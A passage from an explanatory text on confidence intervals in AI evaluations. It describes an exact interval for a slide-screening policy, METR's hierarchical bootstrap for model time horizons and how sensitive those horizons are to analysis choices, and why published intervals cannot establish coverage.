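| Cost as a share of full analysis | Upper limit below 90% | 83.6% | 80.0% to 87.1% |
| Change in the share of healthy slides correctly cleared | Lower limit at least −5 points | −1.4 points | −2.6 to −0.3 points |

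They used an exact interval for the first quantity because the bootstrap would have been unreliable with only one error. The third interval excludes zero, so the policy raised more false alarms than full analysis. The increase was within the margin they had set, so they could acknowledge the small loss and still accept it.

The result is less informative about the smallest tumours. The policy wrongly cleared none of the 18 slides in that category, but the exact interval extends to 18.5%. The new slides also came from the same group of hospitals, so Ahmed and Namira do not present the run as a test in new hospitals.

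### Time horizons and hierarchical resampling

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a hierarchical bootstrap for its "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half of the time. METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success declines on longer tasks. In March 2026, its test set had about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempted each task eight times. To get an interval, METR takes these steps:

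1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Draw tasks with replacement within each drawn family.
3. Draw attempts with replacement within each drawn task.
4. Recompute the weights that reduce the influence of large families, fit the curve again and store h.
5. Repeat many times and take percentiles.

METR's time-horizon intervals are wide. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. METR's earlier intervals typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction.

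The interval widened because models had begun to solve most of the tasks. Even in March 2026, the test set had no task longer than 30 hours, so few tasks were hard enough to show where the best models fail. A resample that omits several of those tasks can give a much higher time horizon. Adding more long tasks would narrow the interval, but adding more bootstrap replicates would not.

The extra width that a hierarchical bootstrap adds is hard to calculate here without a simulation, because METR's metric comes from a fitted curve.

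METR runs this bootstrap separately for each model. This does not affect the interval for each model, but the replicates cannot give a paired interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than one would infer from the separate intervals, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

If two models' intervals each run from half the estimated time horizon to twice the estimate, and their errors are independent, one time horizon would have to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. A ratio of 2.0 would be enough if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and a ratio of 1.55 would be enough if the correlation were 0.8. METR could find the right threshold by drawing the same task families and tasks for every model and storing the ratio of the time horizons in each resample.

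Some choices in the analysis also had large effects on the time horizon estimates in March 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Many human times were also estimates, and correcting for errors in them might lower the time horizons of the leading models by a further 30%, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

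METR observes that estimates under reasonable alternative assumptions mostly stay inside the published intervals. This is reassuring about the size of the changes, but the intervals do not account for them. The bootstrap estimates how the results would vary with other tasks if the curve and the human times were right. Errors in either add to that uncertainty.

Intervals this wide can still be adequate for some purposes. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six to seven months, spans several orders of magnitude and is much less sensitive to the error in any one estimate.

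### Why published intervals cannot establish coverage

Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were still noticeably absent from question-and-answer evaluations of language models, and cited the Llama 3 report as a recent exception. This is one researcher's impression rather than a count of papers. Studies that explain their resampling in enough detail to be examined are also probably not typical.

Published evaluations and reanalyses can show which unit researchers resampled, what they held fixed and how much a different method would have changed the interval's width. Readers cannot tell from them how often the intervals contain the true value, because nobody knows that value and each study usually has only one test set. If a clustered interval is three times as wide as an ordinary one, the choice of method matters, but the reason to prefer the wider interval is still how the items were sampled.

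Repeating a study is the closest substitute for knowing the true value. Tariq and Guinan tested the same four models on 120 questions and later on 144 new ones from the same source, with equal numbers from each task both times. GPT-5.6 Luna led Haiku by 9.2 points in the first sample and 0.7 points in the second. A reader who saw only the first result might have expected much more from a router choosing between these two models.

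A replication tests coverage only indirectly, because the second estimate has its own sampling error. Even if two independent studies are equally precise and their 95% intervals have perfect coverage, the first study's interval will contain the second study's estimate only about 83% of the time.

An 80% chance of distinguishing 95% coverage from 90% requires about 200 independent evaluations with known true values. A simulation can produce that many in minutes for a simple metric, but the true values are unknown in published evaluations of real policies.
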